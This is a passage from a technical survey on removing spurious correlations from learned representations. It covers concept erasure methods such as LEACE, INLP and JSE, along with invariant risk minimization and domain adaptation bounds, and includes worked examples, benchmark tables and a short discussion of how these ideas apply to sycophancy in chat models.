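Accuracy rises as the correlation weakens and reverses because the classifier again depends on the spurious concept, but with the opposite sign. The term −0.8s cancels the part of m that correlates with s in the training data. Once the correlation changes, there is less or nothing to cancel, and the classifier counts s as evidence against the label that s accompanied in training. This improves predictions when the correlation reverses.

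The same overcorrection appears within the training data. When s and m have opposite signs, as they do in about one in five cases, −0.8s has the same sign as m, so the classifier is always right. When the signs agree, it is right only 63% of the time. A researcher who tested the classifier only on cases that break the correlation would see a perfect score.

### Why a better linear eraser doesn't help

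The damage comes from requiring that s be hidden from linear probes, so changing the eraser would not avoid it. To meet that requirement, a linear eraser has to send the direction (1, 0.8) to zero, which leaves only m − 0.8s or a multiple of it. An eraser that deleted s and left m alone would allow a perfect classifier, but it would fail the usual test of erasure because a probe could still predict the sign of s from m with 79.5% accuracy.

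*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves a general version of this for any task and concept that each take two values. Suppose the label is positive more often when the concept is present than when it is absent, and let β be the difference between the two rates. A score that tracks only the label will then be higher on average when the concept is present. Linear erasure removes this difference in averages. If the score still separates positive from negative cases by the same gap d with and without the concept, erasure must lower the scores of cases with the concept by βd relative to the rest. Among the surgeons and nurses, β was 0.8 and d was 2, which gives the 1.6 by which LEACE moved men relative to women. A similar result holds for perfect nonlinear erasure. If the edited representation is independent of the concept overall but still predicts the label, it must carry information about the concept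 among cases with the same label.

The paper measures this damage on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The classifier has to detect a collapsed lung, and the erased concept is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat one. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, from 0.907 to 0.731. Most of the loss came from images that fit the usual pattern of collapsed lungs with a tube and healthy lungs without one. AUROC for telling these two groups apart fell from about 0.95 to 0.61, while for collapsed lungs without a tube it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. A small neural network's overall AUROC fell by only 0.021, because the network could undo much of the shift.

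The loss is small when correlations are weaker. Across 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones, the part of the loss that came from comparing cases with and without the concept averaged 0.011 to 0.014 for linear classifiers. For the most strongly associated third of the pairs, it was 0.031 to 0.039. Erasure is therefore safest when the spurious correlation is weak, which is also when relying on it would help a model least.

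One way to limit the damage is to stop requiring that the unwanted concept be unreadable overall. The paper's variant, TC-LEACE, removes only the differences between X-rays with and without a tube among those with the same diagnosis. This raised the linear AUROC to 0.865. TC-LEACE leaves the association between tube and diagnosis in place by design, so a linear score for collapsed lungs still ranked images by tube status with an AUROC of 0.835. The paper doesn't test whether either classifier would still work if that association changed.

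*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) still requires the concept to be unreadable overall, but also requires the representation's covariance with the task label to stay the same. Its method, SPLICE, tends to keep accuracy higher than earlier erasers when the task and the concept correlate strongly. In the worked example, however, SPLICE can only rescale m − 0.8s, because no other feature survives. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the general point that an eraser with these two constraints discards the same direction as LEACE, so a linear classifier retrained without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either. On the X-rays, the results of linear classifiers retrained after each eraser differed by at most 0.009. Preserving the covariance can still help a later layer that isn't retrained.

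### Probes that use the wrong feature

Erasers that rely on trained probes have a further problem. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe trained to detect the unwanted concept will often use the main-task feature too, even if the concept's own features already predict the concept perfectly and the representation stores the two in separate numbers.

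A linear probe trained to detect the unwanted concept can also use the wanted one, because doing so widens its margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the closest examples. Once the probe classifies every example correctly, further training with the logistic loss slowly widens this margin. Suppose male surgeons have a profession number of 1 and a gender number of 1, and female nurses have −1 and −1. Male nurses are at (−1, 3) and female surgeons at (1, −3). The gender number alone identifies everyone's gender with a margin of 1. A probe that gives both numbers equal weight also does this, but with a margin of 1.41, so training converges to it. INLP then projects out the direction (1, 1), which moves male surgeons and female nurses to the same point, (0, 0), so no classifier can tell their professions apart.

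Kumar and colleagues show that this mixing occurs whenever the main-task feature separates the concept's values among the examples closest to the ideal probe's boundary. Later rounds of INLP cannot undo the damage from the first, and enough rounds can delete everything in the representation.

To test this in practice, they trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the concept could not help them predict the label. They then fitted INLP on data in which the concept did vary. A good eraser should leave these "clean" classifiers unaffected. One task used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier had to judge whether the second sentence contradicted the first, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". INLP eventually reduced this classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation except zero. On two tasks with tweets, where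 the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% whenever there was a correlation.

Stopping INLP early to limit this damage can make a clean classifier depend more on the spurious concept. Kumar and colleagues tested this on a synthetic task in which the classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and sentence length was the spurious concept. When the two labels agreed in 80% of the examples and the researchers stopped INLP as soon as accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure. INLP had mixed length into the feature that the classifier was using.

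Adversarial training did little better. On MultiNLI it reduced reliance on negation words but did not end it, and on the tweets it made no significant difference. When Kumar and colleagues began with a clean classifier, adversarial training made it start using the concept. They also argue that the adversary's accuracy is an unreliable measure of removal. If the concept and the task label agree 80% of the time, an adversary can reach 80% accuracy from the main-task feature alone, whether the concept has been completely removed or hardly removed at all.

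In most of these tests, the main-task classifier stayed fixed while INLP changed its input. Retraining the classifier could repair some of the mixing, but it could not restore information that INLP had deleted. The results cover only INLP and adversarial training, so the claim that other probe-based methods will fail similarly is a conjecture. The results still undermine the standard test of whether a model uses a concept, because accuracy dropped after erasure even for classifiers that had never used the concept.

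### Estimating both concepts at once

The erasers so far look only at the spurious concept. Joint Subspace Estimation, or JSE, the method of Holstege and colleagues, also uses the task labels, so that each concept can claim its own part of the representation. It fits two probes together, one with weights w_sp for the spurious concept and one with weights w_mt for the main task, and requires their directions to be perpendicular:

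$$\min_{w_{sp},\,w_{mt}}\;\sum_{i}\ell\big(w_{sp}\cdot z_i,\;y_{sp,i}\big)+\ell\big(w_{mt}\cdot z_i,\;y_{mt,i}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_{sp}\cdot w_{mt}=0$$

Two directions can be perpendicular even if the features along them correlate. In the worked example, s and m lie on perpendicular axes, so JSE can attribute s to the concept and m to the task. It then deletes s and leaves m unchanged, even though a probe can still predict the concept from m.

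Real concepts usually occupy several directions, so JSE works in two nested loops:

1. Fit the pair of probes, project out the main-task direction, and repeat until no main-task direction is left.
2. Take the spurious direction found in what remains, and remove it from the original representations.
3. Start again from the edited representations, and stop when no further spurious direction turns up.

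JSE treats a direction as spurious only if it passes two statistical tests. First, the direction must predict the spurious label better than always guessing the more common value, which is also INLP's criterion. Second, it must predict the spurious label better than it predicts the task label, which prevents JSE from deleting a main-task feature that merely correlates with the concept. Both tests give equal weight to the four combinations of task label and concept. Otherwise the common combinations, in which the two labels are indistinguishable, would dominate.

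Holstege and colleagues compared JSE with older erasers on three benchmarks. Waterbirds contains images of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious concept is the person's sex. In their version of MultiNLI, the spurious concept is a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. They fine-tuned an image network or BERT on data with the spurious correlation, then erased the concept from the last layer and trained a new linear classifier. They chose each method's settings using only data with the training correlation, so the test conditions were new to every method.

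The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets, when 90% of the training examples followed the correlation and the test data had no such correlation. The last row gives results for plain training of the final layer with the four groups sampled equally often.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.4% (86.7%) | 55.3% (78.9%) | 49.7% (74.3%) |
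| INLP | 71.8% (82.0%) | 57.4% (73.0%) | 48.1% (55.0%) |
| RLACE | 57.4% (77.5%) | 57.2% (73.4%) | 61.2% (78.3%) |
| LEACE | 61.1% (78.5%) | 59.6% (73.5%) | 67.6% (79.8%) |
| JSE | 87.8% (90.4%) | 74.4% (84.9%) | 63.4% (79.9%) |
| Balanced sampling | 87.6% (90.4%) | 77.9% (84.4%) | 68.8% (80.7%) |

On the two image benchmarks, JSE performs far better than the other erasers. The older erasers all have lower average accuracy than plain training, and on Waterbirds their worst-group accuracy is lower too. The damage grows with the correlation in the training data, as the theory predicts. With no correlation, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was about 87.5% after LEACE and 87.3% with plain training. At 70%, it was 81.0% after LEACE and 83.6% with plain training, and at 80%, it was 73.7% and 81.7%.

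The accuracies for separate groups on Waterbirds, again with a training correlation of 90%, show what went wrong:

| Method | Landbird on land (common) | Waterbird on water (common) | Landbird on water (rare) | Waterbird on land (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 98.4% | 92.0% | 77.5% | 72.9% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 78.6% | 91.1% | 95.4% |
| JSE | 91.9% | 88.8% | 89.6% | 89.6% |

After LEACE, the classifier did worse on the common groups than on the rare ones, so it was treating a land background as evidence for a waterbird. The same reversal occurred with INLP and RLACE, and with LEACE and RLACE on the other two benchmarks. A method for highlighting the parts of an image that affect a prediction also showed that, after INLP, the network labeled one waterbird a landbird because of the water behind it.

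These numbers closely resemble those in the worked example. Holstege and colleagues also tested the erasers on artificial data that differ from the example mainly in having noisy labels and some irrelevant extra features. When the correlation was 0.8 in training and zero at test time, accuracy after LEACE was about 56% in the two common groups and 92% in the two rare ones. The formula, which leaves out label noise, gives 57% and 100%. Average accuracy was 73.8% after LEACE, 81.9% with plain training and 83.3% after JSE.

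They also repeated the test with BERT fine-tuned only on sentence pairs without the exclamation marks, then fitted each eraser on data that included the marks. JSE left accuracy on uncorrelated test data intact. The other erasers lowered it, especially when the correlation in the data used to fit them was stronger.

### How far better separation can go

JSE shows that much of the damage is avoidable, at least for images. But there are several reasons to doubt that better methods will separate every pair of concepts.

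JSE assumes that the two concepts lie in perpendicular directions, but nothing guarantees this. Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the scale of the representation's numbers. If a network doubled one of these numbers and the next layer halved the corresponding weight, the model would behave exactly as before, but directions that had been perpendicular might no longer be. The assumption is therefore about how trained networks happen to store concepts. When Holstege and colleagues tested JSE on artificial data in which the directions met at 75° instead of 90°, it removed a little of the main-task feature and left a little of the spurious one, but still beat the other erasers. A 75° angle is a mild violation, and smaller angles would presumably do more harm. Holstege and colleagues also argue that concepts with many dimensions leave enough room to find perpendicular parts that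 are still informative, and the image results are consistent with that.

The text results are less encouraging. On MultiNLI, JSE and LEACE had almost the same average accuracy but erred in opposite directions. With JSE, the classifier's accuracy was 94% and 88% in the common groups but 74% and 63% in the rare ones, so it was still relying on the exclamation marks. LEACE overcorrected, with 69% and 68% in the common groups and 92% and 90% in the rare ones. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on correlated data makes the two concepts overlap in BERT's representations. The clean-BERT test supports this, because JSE did not harm a model that had never trained on the correlation. If they are right, separation works worst on the models that most need it, those that have already learned to rely on the cue.

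Strong correlations also leave few examples that break the pattern, and only those examples show which feature belongs to which concept. At a correlation of 95%, Waterbirds has about 240 among its 4,775 training images. JSE's worst-group accuracy there was 83.3%, compared with 86.4% for balanced sampling. The gap was wider on CelebA, at 71.1% compared with 76.2%. More data should help JSE, since its errors in this range seem to come from noise. But INLP got worse on the artificial data as the sample grew, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect that the main-task feature predicts the concept.

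Balanced sampling uses the same labels as JSE and is much simpler, so JSE's results alone don't justify erasure. JSE did do better on the artificial data, where its worst-group accuracy at a correlation of 0.8 was 81.4%, against 75.0% for balanced sampling. The spurious feature in that data varies continuously, and balancing a yes/no label for it doesn't make it independent of the main-task feature. JSE also did slightly better than balanced sampling on Waterbirds and CelebA when only 500 images had labels for the spurious concept.

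Removing several concepts does more damage than removing one. In one CelebA experiment, sex and eyeglasses correlated with hair color. For groups defined by hair color and sex, JSE raised worst-group accuracy from 67.8% to 80.0% when it removed only sex, and to 78.7% when it removed both concepts. For groups defined by hair color and glasses, worst-group accuracy was 64.0% with plain training, 74.2% after removing only glasses, and 69.0% after removing both. The test set had only 30 blond people with glasses, so the figures for glasses are rough.

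If every cow stands on grass and every penguin on snow, the animal and background labels are identical, so JSE cannot distinguish the direction that represents the animal from the one that represents the background. Photographs from places where the correlation differs might help, but more photographs of the same kind would not.

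## When can a model in theory learn to ignore a spurious feature?

No method could do better than JSE on photographs in which the animal and the background are perfectly correlated, because a rule based on either one fits the photographs equally well. In statistical terms, the right rule is not identified.

The developer has to provide other information that favors the animal over the background. They can collect photographs from several environments, such as countries, in which the correlation between animal and background differs. They can label the background of every photograph, as JSE requires, although this helps only if some photographs depart from the usual pairing of animal and background. Or they can specify the background as the unwanted concept and remove it using other data, for example by fitting an eraser to photographs of empty fields. Most of the theory concerns environments,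 because they might also reveal spurious features that nobody has thought of.

### Relations that stay the same

The idea goes back to work on causation by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. If a set S contains all the direct causes of an answer Y, then Y depends on them in the same way in every environment, provided that nothing interferes with Y itself. In the linear case,

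$$Y^e = X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e$$

where e is the environment, X the features, γ a list of coefficients that are zero outside S, and ε noise that is independent of the features in S. The features may follow any distribution, but γ and the distribution of the noise must be the same everywhere.

Their method, invariant causal prediction, looks for such a set by elimination:

1. For every subset of the features, fit a regression that predicts Y, and test whether its coefficients and the size of its errors are the same in every environment.
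2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Keep only the features that appear in every subset that passes.

If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every feature that the method keeps belongs to S. The tradeoff is that the method often keeps very few features. With only one environment, there is nothing to compare, so even the empty subset passes and the method returns no features.

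A developer with only one dataset can split it into environments. Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the split depends on something that Y does not affect, such as the date of a photograph. Splitting on a consequence of Y can destroy the invariance. For the chest X-rays, splitting by hospital might be fine, but splitting by the presence of a chest tube would not be, because doctors insert the tube to treat the collapsed lung.

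Invariant causal prediction doesn't suit images. Even twenty features give it more than a million subsets to test, and a photograph has far more pixels than twenty. More importantly, a single pixel isn't a cause in the way that a gene or a drug dose is.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, is an attempt to learn the right features instead of choosing among given ones. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduce it with a small example in which Y has one cause and one effect:

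$$X_1 \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal N(0,1)$$

The variance σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of Y then has these coefficients:

| Features used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, the cause | 1 | 1 |
| X₂, the effect | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

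Only the coefficient of the cause, X₁, is stable. But plain training on the pooled data relies mostly on X₂, which tracks Y with much less noise than X₁ does, so the resulting model's predictions go badly wrong if something later changes X₂. Invariant causal prediction also fails, because the error variance of the rule based on X₁ doubles between the environments. IRM therefore requires only that the best prediction rule be the same across environments, regardless of the size of the errors.

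The network has two parts, a representation Φ and a classifier w on top of it. With Rᵉ as the average error in environment e, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}\,R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

This is a two-level problem. The outer level minimizes total error, while the inner level requires that, in each environment separately, no other classifier on the same representation would do better. Suppose Φ encodes the background, which matches the animal in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's. The best classifier for the second country relies more on the background, so no single classifier is best for both countries, and this requirement rules out Φ.

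Solving the problem exactly is impractical, because every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big\|^2$$

Now Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is only a number that multiplies it. If making all predictions slightly more or less confident would reduce the error in some environment, the slope of that environment's error at w = 1 is not zero, so the penalty is positive.

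They tested the method on Colored MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that a random 25% of labels are wrong. Each digit is red or green, and the color matches the label (including the wrong ones) 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Color therefore predicts the label better than the digit's shape does in training, but much worse in the test.

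| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

IRM almost matches a network trained without color, although its training data doesn't label color as spurious. But the comparison with plain training favored IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, and chose those for plain training arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues tried many random settings for both, IRM still had a clearly lower test error. However, choosing among the IRM networks by their training objective would have selected one that did worse in the test than always predicting zero, the noncommittal answer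 when the labels are −1 and +1. So the developer still needed information about the test environment to choose the settings.

### How many environments IRM needs

Colored MNIST has two training environments and only one spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that the number of environments relative to the number of spurious features matters. In its model, the label shifts the averages of two groups of Gaussian features. The shift is the same in every environment for main-task features but varies for spurious features. The network's input is a mixture of both groups, and it has unlimited training data from each environment.

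A small example shows how IRM can fail when the mixture is linear. Suppose there are two spurious cues, the background and an agency's logo, each with variance 1. The table gives their averages for cows, and the averages for penguins are the negatives of these.

| Environment | Background | Logo | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Country B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Country C | 2 | 2 | 4 |

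The sum of the two cues is stable between countries A and B, although neither cue is stable on its own. The best classifier gives the sum the same weight in both countries, so the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. Using the sum also lowers the training error, so a network that uses it scores better under IRM than one that uses only the animal. In a country where the cues average −2 and −1, the network that uses the sum would treat the background and logo as evidence for the wrong animal. Adding country C to the training data fixes this, because no combination of the two cues has the same average in all three countries.

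Each new environment adds a condition that a misleading combination of features must meet. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, except in rare coincidences, IRM's best solution uses no spurious features if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, it always uses some. They expect that there will typically be too few environments, since images have many features that could vary and developers seldom have more than a few environments.

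If the mixture is nonlinear, as in any real image, even more environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that uses only main-task features for inputs close to the training environments and also uses the spurious ones everywhere else. In high dimensions, almost every training example is close enough that the predictor ignores the spurious features, so its IRM penalty is exponentially small. In an environment far enough away, the predictor gives the same answers as a plainly trained model on nearly every example, and if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong about 97% of the time. It is unclear whether ordinary training would ever produce such a predictor, since the network would have to learn where its training data end.

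### What the practical penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which unlimited data and additional environments do not fix. For squared error, the penalty is zero whenever

$$\mathbb E\big[(\Phi(X)-Y)\,\Phi(X)\big]=0$$

in each environment. This is a single condition on an average, so predictions that are too confident for some inputs can make up for predictions that are not confident enough for others.

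Their example reduces Colored MNIST to two bits. The label is −1 or +1, the digit matches it 90% of the time, and the color fails to match it with a probability β that depends on the environment. Let a be the prediction when digit and color both point to +1, and b the prediction when the digit points to +1 and the color to −1. By symmetry, the predictions in the opposite cases are −a and −b. The condition works out as

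$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2=(0.9-\beta)\,a+(\beta-0.1)\,b$$

This equation is linear in β, so a pair (a, b) that satisfies it in two environments satisfies it in all of them. Four pairs do so. The pair (0, 0) makes no prediction, and (0.8, 0.8) is the invariant predictor, which ignores color. The other two, (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956), depend heavily on color.

With training environments at β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, the pair (0.956, 0.294) has the lowest training error of the four, so a large penalty selects it. When the color correlation reverses, at β = 0.9, this pair's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for plain training and 0.18 for the invariant predictor. Here the penalty increases the model's reliance on color instead of removing it.

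The failure is milder than these losses suggest. All three predictors still follow the digit when digit and color disagree, so they classify 90% of cases correctly and differ only in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with the same correlations, IRM did about as well as plain training.

Sampling noise can also make the exact constraint fail. In three environments where the color mismatch rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the digit mismatch rate is always 0.25, the constraint leads to the right predictor. Kamath and colleagues then changed these rates by at most 0.005, about as much as a finite sample might change them. The only predictor that still met the constraint was the one that always outputs zero. A softer penalty avoids this failure, but nobody has a principled way to choose its weight λ.

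### When plain training is enough

Whether IRM has any advantage depends on how the spurious correlation arises. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes correlations that carry extra information about the label from those that don't.

In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are wrong, and color follows the label even when the label is wrong. Color therefore helps predict the label even when the digit is known, so ordinary training will use color no matter how much data it has. For linear and polynomial models of this kind, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM gets within about √ε of the right predictor with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². The proof again requires a large number of environments, and for polynomial models that number grows as a power of the number of features.

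They also built a version without wrong labels, in which color and label correlate only because of which images the dataset includes. Once the digit is known, the color gives no further information about the label. IRM and plain training then approach the right predictor at a similar rate, and neither had a clear advantage in the experiments. In a third version, a hidden common cause links the color to the errors in the labels. IRM's test error was 45%, much better than the 70% of plain training but hardly better than guessing.

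Photographs of cows and penguins mostly resemble the version without wrong labels, because people can easily tell the animals apart. In theory, plain training should therefore learn to ignore the background. But the theorem assumes that the training data contains enough examples of every kind of input. On Waterbirds, where the labels are also accurate, plain training still did much worse on the rare groups than on the common ones. That gap comes from limited data and from features that are hard to learn, and IRM's theory does little to address either.

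### Matching the wrong distribution

An older approach applies adversarial training to the environments themselves, with an adversary that tries to predict which environment an example came from. Developers use this when they have labeled photographs from one place, the source, and only unlabeled photographs from another, the target. The justification is a bound on the target error. Leaving out a term for sampling noise,

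$$\varepsilon_T\;\le\;\varepsilon_S+\tfrac12\,d+\lambda^*$$

where ε_S is the source error, d measures how well a classifier can tell the two sets of representations apart, and λ* is the lowest total error that any single classifier can have on both. Training reduces the first two terms, and the hope is that the third is small.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that matching the representations can itself make the third term large. In its example, the source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have the label 1. The target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ have the label 1. A classifier that assigns the label 1 only to inputs between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both. An encoder that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and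 1, so no adversary can tell them apart. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any classifier that uses these representations is therefore wrong about each point in either the source or the target, but never both. Its two error rates add up to 100%, so if it is perfect on the source, it is wrong on the entire target.

Even a sensible encoder can't prevent errors if the labels have different frequencies in the source and target data. Suppose half of the source photographs show cows, compared with 90% of the target photographs. If the representations match perfectly, a classifier answers "cow" equally often on both sets. If it also makes no mistakes on the source, it answers "cow" half the time, so it misclassifies at least 40% of the target photographs. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the combined source and target error that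 also covers imperfect matching. For perfect matching and no source error, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives this bound as half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two label distributions, a measure of how much they differ. The bound is much lower than 40% in this example, but it also implies that better matching makes the combined error worse.

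This is the damage that LEACE did to the chest X-rays, with the environment in place of the tube.

Matching the representations separately for each label avoids this, but Arjovsky and colleagues note that it fails if the main-task features themselves vary between environments, for example if one contains more sevens than another. Which quantity should match depends on what causes what. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) worked this out in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if changing only the concept would never change its output:

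$$f\big(X(z)\big)=f\big(X(z')\big)\quad\text{for all values } z, z' \text{ of the concept}$$

Here X(z) is the input as it would have been with the concept set to z. A concept is unused if this condition holds. The definition is hard to check directly, because nobody can observe the same review written about a different film, but it has consequences that we can observe in ordinary data.

Suppose a classifier predicts a reviewer's star rating from the text of a review, and the spurious concept is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text. If comedies get better ratings in the dataset, a classifier that ignores genre will still give comedies higher scores on average, as it should. Its scores should be independent of genre only among reviews with the same rating.

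Now suppose the classifier predicts whether readers will vote a review helpful. The text influences this label, and genre might correlate with the votes only because fans of some genres vote more generously. In that case, the predictions of a classifier that ignores genre should be independent of genre across all reviews. Comparing only reviews with the same votes would create a misleading association between its predictions and genre.

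The chest X-rays are like the star ratings, because the collapsed lung affects the image and also leads doctors to insert the tube. TC-LEACE, which removes differences only within each diagnosis, therefore imposes the more appropriate condition, and LEACE imposes the wrong one. The dataset alone doesn't show this, so someone has to know how hospitals work. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a predictor can meet them and still depend on the concept.

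### How different the environments must be

Counting environments is a crude measure, since two countries with nearly the same photographs are hardly better than one. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much the environments differ. Its separation parameter γ is roughly the largest difference between environments in the average of any spurious feature, comparing examples with the same main-task features. If environments can differ only in how strongly the label affects the spurious features, and that strength is the same in all of them, then γ is zero and no amount of data can identify the main-task features.

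For linear models with Gaussian features, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$n^*\;\propto\;\frac{k\,(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2}$$

where d is the total number of dimensions, k the number of main-task dimensions and |𝓔| the number of environments. With fewer than half this many examples, every method has a large error in the worst case. With more than twice as many, some method has an error that shrinks steadily as the data grow. Halving the separation quadruples the data required, while halving the number of environments only doubles it.

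Simulations fit this pattern. When the task was to pick out the 4 main-task features among 20, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correct choices from 20%, the same as random picking, to 100%. That change reduces the data needed by a factor of 36, according to the formula.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones. This is plausible, but in theory diversity can't fully make up for having too few environments. Their threshold assumes that the environments differ along every spurious direction, which requires at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem has the same requirement.

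Their other main result is that finding the main-task features can be computationally infeasible even when there is enough data to identify them. They assume that no fast algorithm can find a hidden combination of a few features that predicts the label, although exhaustive search can find it in exponential time with a reasonable amount of data. They then add a spurious feature whose relation to the label differs between environments. Any fast method that recovered the main-task direction from these environments would also solve the original search problem, which contradicts the assumption.

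The proof depends on that assumption. Similar problems are widely believed to be hard, but Zhou and colleagues don't derive their assumption from the hardness of any of them. The construction also has less to do with spurious features than the paper's title suggests. A simple comparison of covariances between environments exposes the added spurious feature. Finding the main-task feature is hard, and it would be just as hard without a spurious feature.

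Their results on Colored MNIST, with γ set to 0.4, are less dramatic. The table shows accuracy after the color correlation changes. The oracle receives only gray images, and the color adversary is a network trained to suppress color information.

| Method | 500 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Color adversary | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| Oracle | 82.0% | 93.0% |

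The oracle's 93% accuracy is far above the 75% ceiling of the original Colored MNIST, so this version must have cleaner labels, and the two sets of results are not comparable. According to Ahuja and colleagues' analysis, cleaner labels should also make plain training more competitive, as happened here. IRM's three-point lead over plain training at 500 examples is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Quadrupling the data improved plain training by 21 points. Specifying the unwanted concept, as the color adversary and the oracle do, helped more than IRM at both dataset sizes.

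One result doesn't fit the theory. With 2,000 examples and γ set to zero, color correlates with the label equally in every environment, so there is no difference between environments for IRM to use. Yet IRM's worst-group accuracy was 61%, against 54% for plain training. That 7-point gap is almost as large as the 8-point gap at γ = 0.8, where the accuracies were 84% and 76%. Much of IRM's advantage in these tests may therefore come from some other effect of the penalty, such as discouraging overconfident predictions, rather than from invariance.

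### What carries over to language models

The identification problem applies unchanged to language models, as in the greatest-common-divisor data of Azarbal and colleagues. Earlier training can bias a pretrained model toward one of the features that fit the data equally well, and in that experiment it biased the model toward the wrong one.

Environments are harder to get, because training text is rarely labeled with the conditions that produced it. A developer could split the data by website, date, language or rater, and Peters and colleagues' rule gives some guidance on which splits are safe. Splitting conversations by topic should be safe because the topic comes before the answer, but splitting them by whether the user thanked the model would not be, because the thanks come after it. Websites and raters also differ in hundreds of ways, and a language model could surely use more cues than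 there are environments anyone could label. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem implies that some combination of cues would then look stable without being so.

Some unwanted features have the same relation to the rating in every environment, so IRM would keep them. For example, raters in every country and on every topic might slightly prefer answers that agree with them. Agreement would then not be spurious in the causal sense, since it would cause a higher rating. Invariance learning can find features whose effect varies, but developers consider sycophancy bad whether or not its effect varies. Collecting more environments with the same kind of raters doesn't help with such biases.

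Ahuja and colleagues' distinction is probably the most useful part of the theory for chat models. When the question determines the answer and the model can work it out, the user's opinion adds no information. Plain training should be enough to teach the model to ignore that opinion, provided the data include plenty of users who are wrong. When the model can't work out the answer, an opinion that is right 90% of the time is useful evidence, and a model trained this way will keep using it however much data there is. This suggests that sycophancy should be easiest to train away in arithmetic and hardest on questions near the limit of what the model knows.

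The numerical results don't transfer to chat models. The theorems cover models that predict a single label, mostly linear ones with Gaussian features, whereas a chat model writes whole paragraphs. Nobody knows how many main-task or spurious dimensions a chat model's representations have, so nobody can calculate Zhou and colleagues' threshold for it.

The remaining option is to name the concept, as erasure does. Erasure needs no environments and works in principle even for a bias that never varies, as long as the developer can find the concept in data where it isn't tied to the right answer. But it covers only the concepts the developer names, so removing agreement from a reward model doesn't address its preference for long answers.

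## Have invariance and erasure methods beaten plain training on benchmarks?

Before 2020, papers on invariance learning usually reported that their method beat plain training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) then compared eight such methods with carefully tuned plain training, and none did clearly better. But on benchmarks with one known spurious feature, some methods beat plain training by 10 or 20 points. Which result matters more depends on which benchmark better resembles the conditions in which a model will be used.

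### DomainBed

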